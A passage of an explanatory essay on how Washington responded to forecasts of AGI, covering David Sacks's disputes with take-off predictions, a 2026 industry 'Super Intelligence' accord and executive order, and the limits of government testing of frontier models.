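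The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that both the Biden and Trump administrations acted as "chief enabler" of a race to AGI. It also thinks the race gives governments an excuse to neglect the harms of today's AI. The "chief enabler" claim fits Washington's spending and trade policies better than it fits officials' beliefs, since a government can help its companies win the race without expecting them to build AGI by 2030.

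### Officials and critics who resisted

Skeptics also had ways to reach officials. Kannegieter's 2024 critique of Aschenbrenner set out obstacles to AGI by 2027 and appeared in Lawfare, which many national security lawyers read. David Sacks, himself a San Francisco investor, put up the most powerful resistance while he was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

Two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Sacks wrote on X, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." In the post, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he said the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the leading models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were becoming more specialized.

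This was a fair test of whether a take-off had already begun, because a lab whose AI was rapidly improving itself should have pulled further ahead. It was a poor test of whether one would come later. The best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, didn't have AI automating research until 2027, so its readers should have expected models to still be leapfrogging one another in August 2025. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that Sacks hedged by adding that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

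Sacks revised his views that summer, and Kokotajlo and Lifland lengthened their timelines at about the same time. All three had seen the same slower progress, but they disagreed about whether it delayed a take-off or disproved the idea.

By January 2026 Sacks was instead arguing that pessimism about AI could make America lose the race with China, according to Fortune (2026). This argument concerns the effects of pessimism, and it could be true even if the pessimists were right. He had left the post by June, so he did not have to respond for the White House when METR found that fall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

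Sacks's career shows that the Bay Area sent Washington several messages at once. Marc Andreessen, another investor from the region, said that Biden officials had told him in May 2024 that they would allow only two or three large AI companies and directly control them. Klein played a clip of this claim for Buchanan, who had met Andreessen once and remembered a conversation about startups and competition. Buchanan said the administration's record showed that it wanted many competitors. Whichever account is more accurate, Andreessen became an adviser to Trump and did not promote the doomers' views.

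### "Super Intelligence" becomes the official term

In July 2026, more than a thousand lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort on pacing automated AI research. On September 29, the heads of six large technology companies met Trump at the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence.

The accord did not give the employees what they had asked for. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, all voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry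 accord*).

On the same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). In the title of its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House said he was inaugurating "The Era of Super Intelligence".

The order adopted San Francisco's term "superintelligence" without its original meaning. Nick Bostrom uses the word for something far beyond the human level in almost everything, but under the order a federal agency can use it for a spam filter. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November that the legal definition of AI had not changed. Mentions of superintelligence in federal documents will jump suddenly in late 2026, but the increase will not show what officials expect.

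Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials, and it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force's lack of legal powers is not good evidence that the administration expects a long timeline. A government that was sure of superintelligence by 2028 would probably want a body with such powers, but Trump's officials dislike regulation in general.

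Officials disagreed about working with China on AI safety. Trump rejected calls to do so, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A day after that story, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reported that the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Bessent also said that the labs must take responsibility for their risks. A warning system is useful whenever AI can cause a serious accident, and the attack on Hugging Face had already shown that it can.

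The predicted dates kept reaching Washington. In November, Defense One, a news site for national security professionals, ran a story saying that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year (Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*). The administration had not publicly adopted any such date. A short timeline would matter most to voters because of jobs, but The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) said it was unclear how Vance's views on jobs might become policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said that no country seemed to have a well-thought-out plan for AI's effects on workers.

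### What the government can check for itself

The military funded earlier technologies of this importance, such as nuclear weapons and GPS, so the government understood them from the start. Buchanan told Klein that AI was different because private companies had paid for it, and officials depended on those companies to explain it.

Biden's 2023 order tried to fix this by making the largest labs share their safety test results. Trump repealed it in January 2025. The order applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a weakness nobody could have seen clearly at the time. By Jared Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. Unless officials had lowered the threshold, labs would not have had to share results under the order for some of the most capable models in the world.

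The government still had people who could test models. The AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and continued under Trump as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order of June 2, 2026, led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, with priority access for the government. The process is confidential. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

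The accord leaves more of the checking to the companies. Reuters reported in December that the six had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may also let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards. An industry body polices stockbrokers in a similar way, but a federal agency with legal powers supervises that body.

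Testing a finished model can show whether it can break into a power company's network, but not how soon a much better model will follow. To judge a forecast of AGI by 2028, officials would need to know how quickly a lab's algorithms are improving and how much of the research AI is doing. METR saw some of that information at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of what METR found most informative before the public could read it. Because the federal framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government has seen this information.
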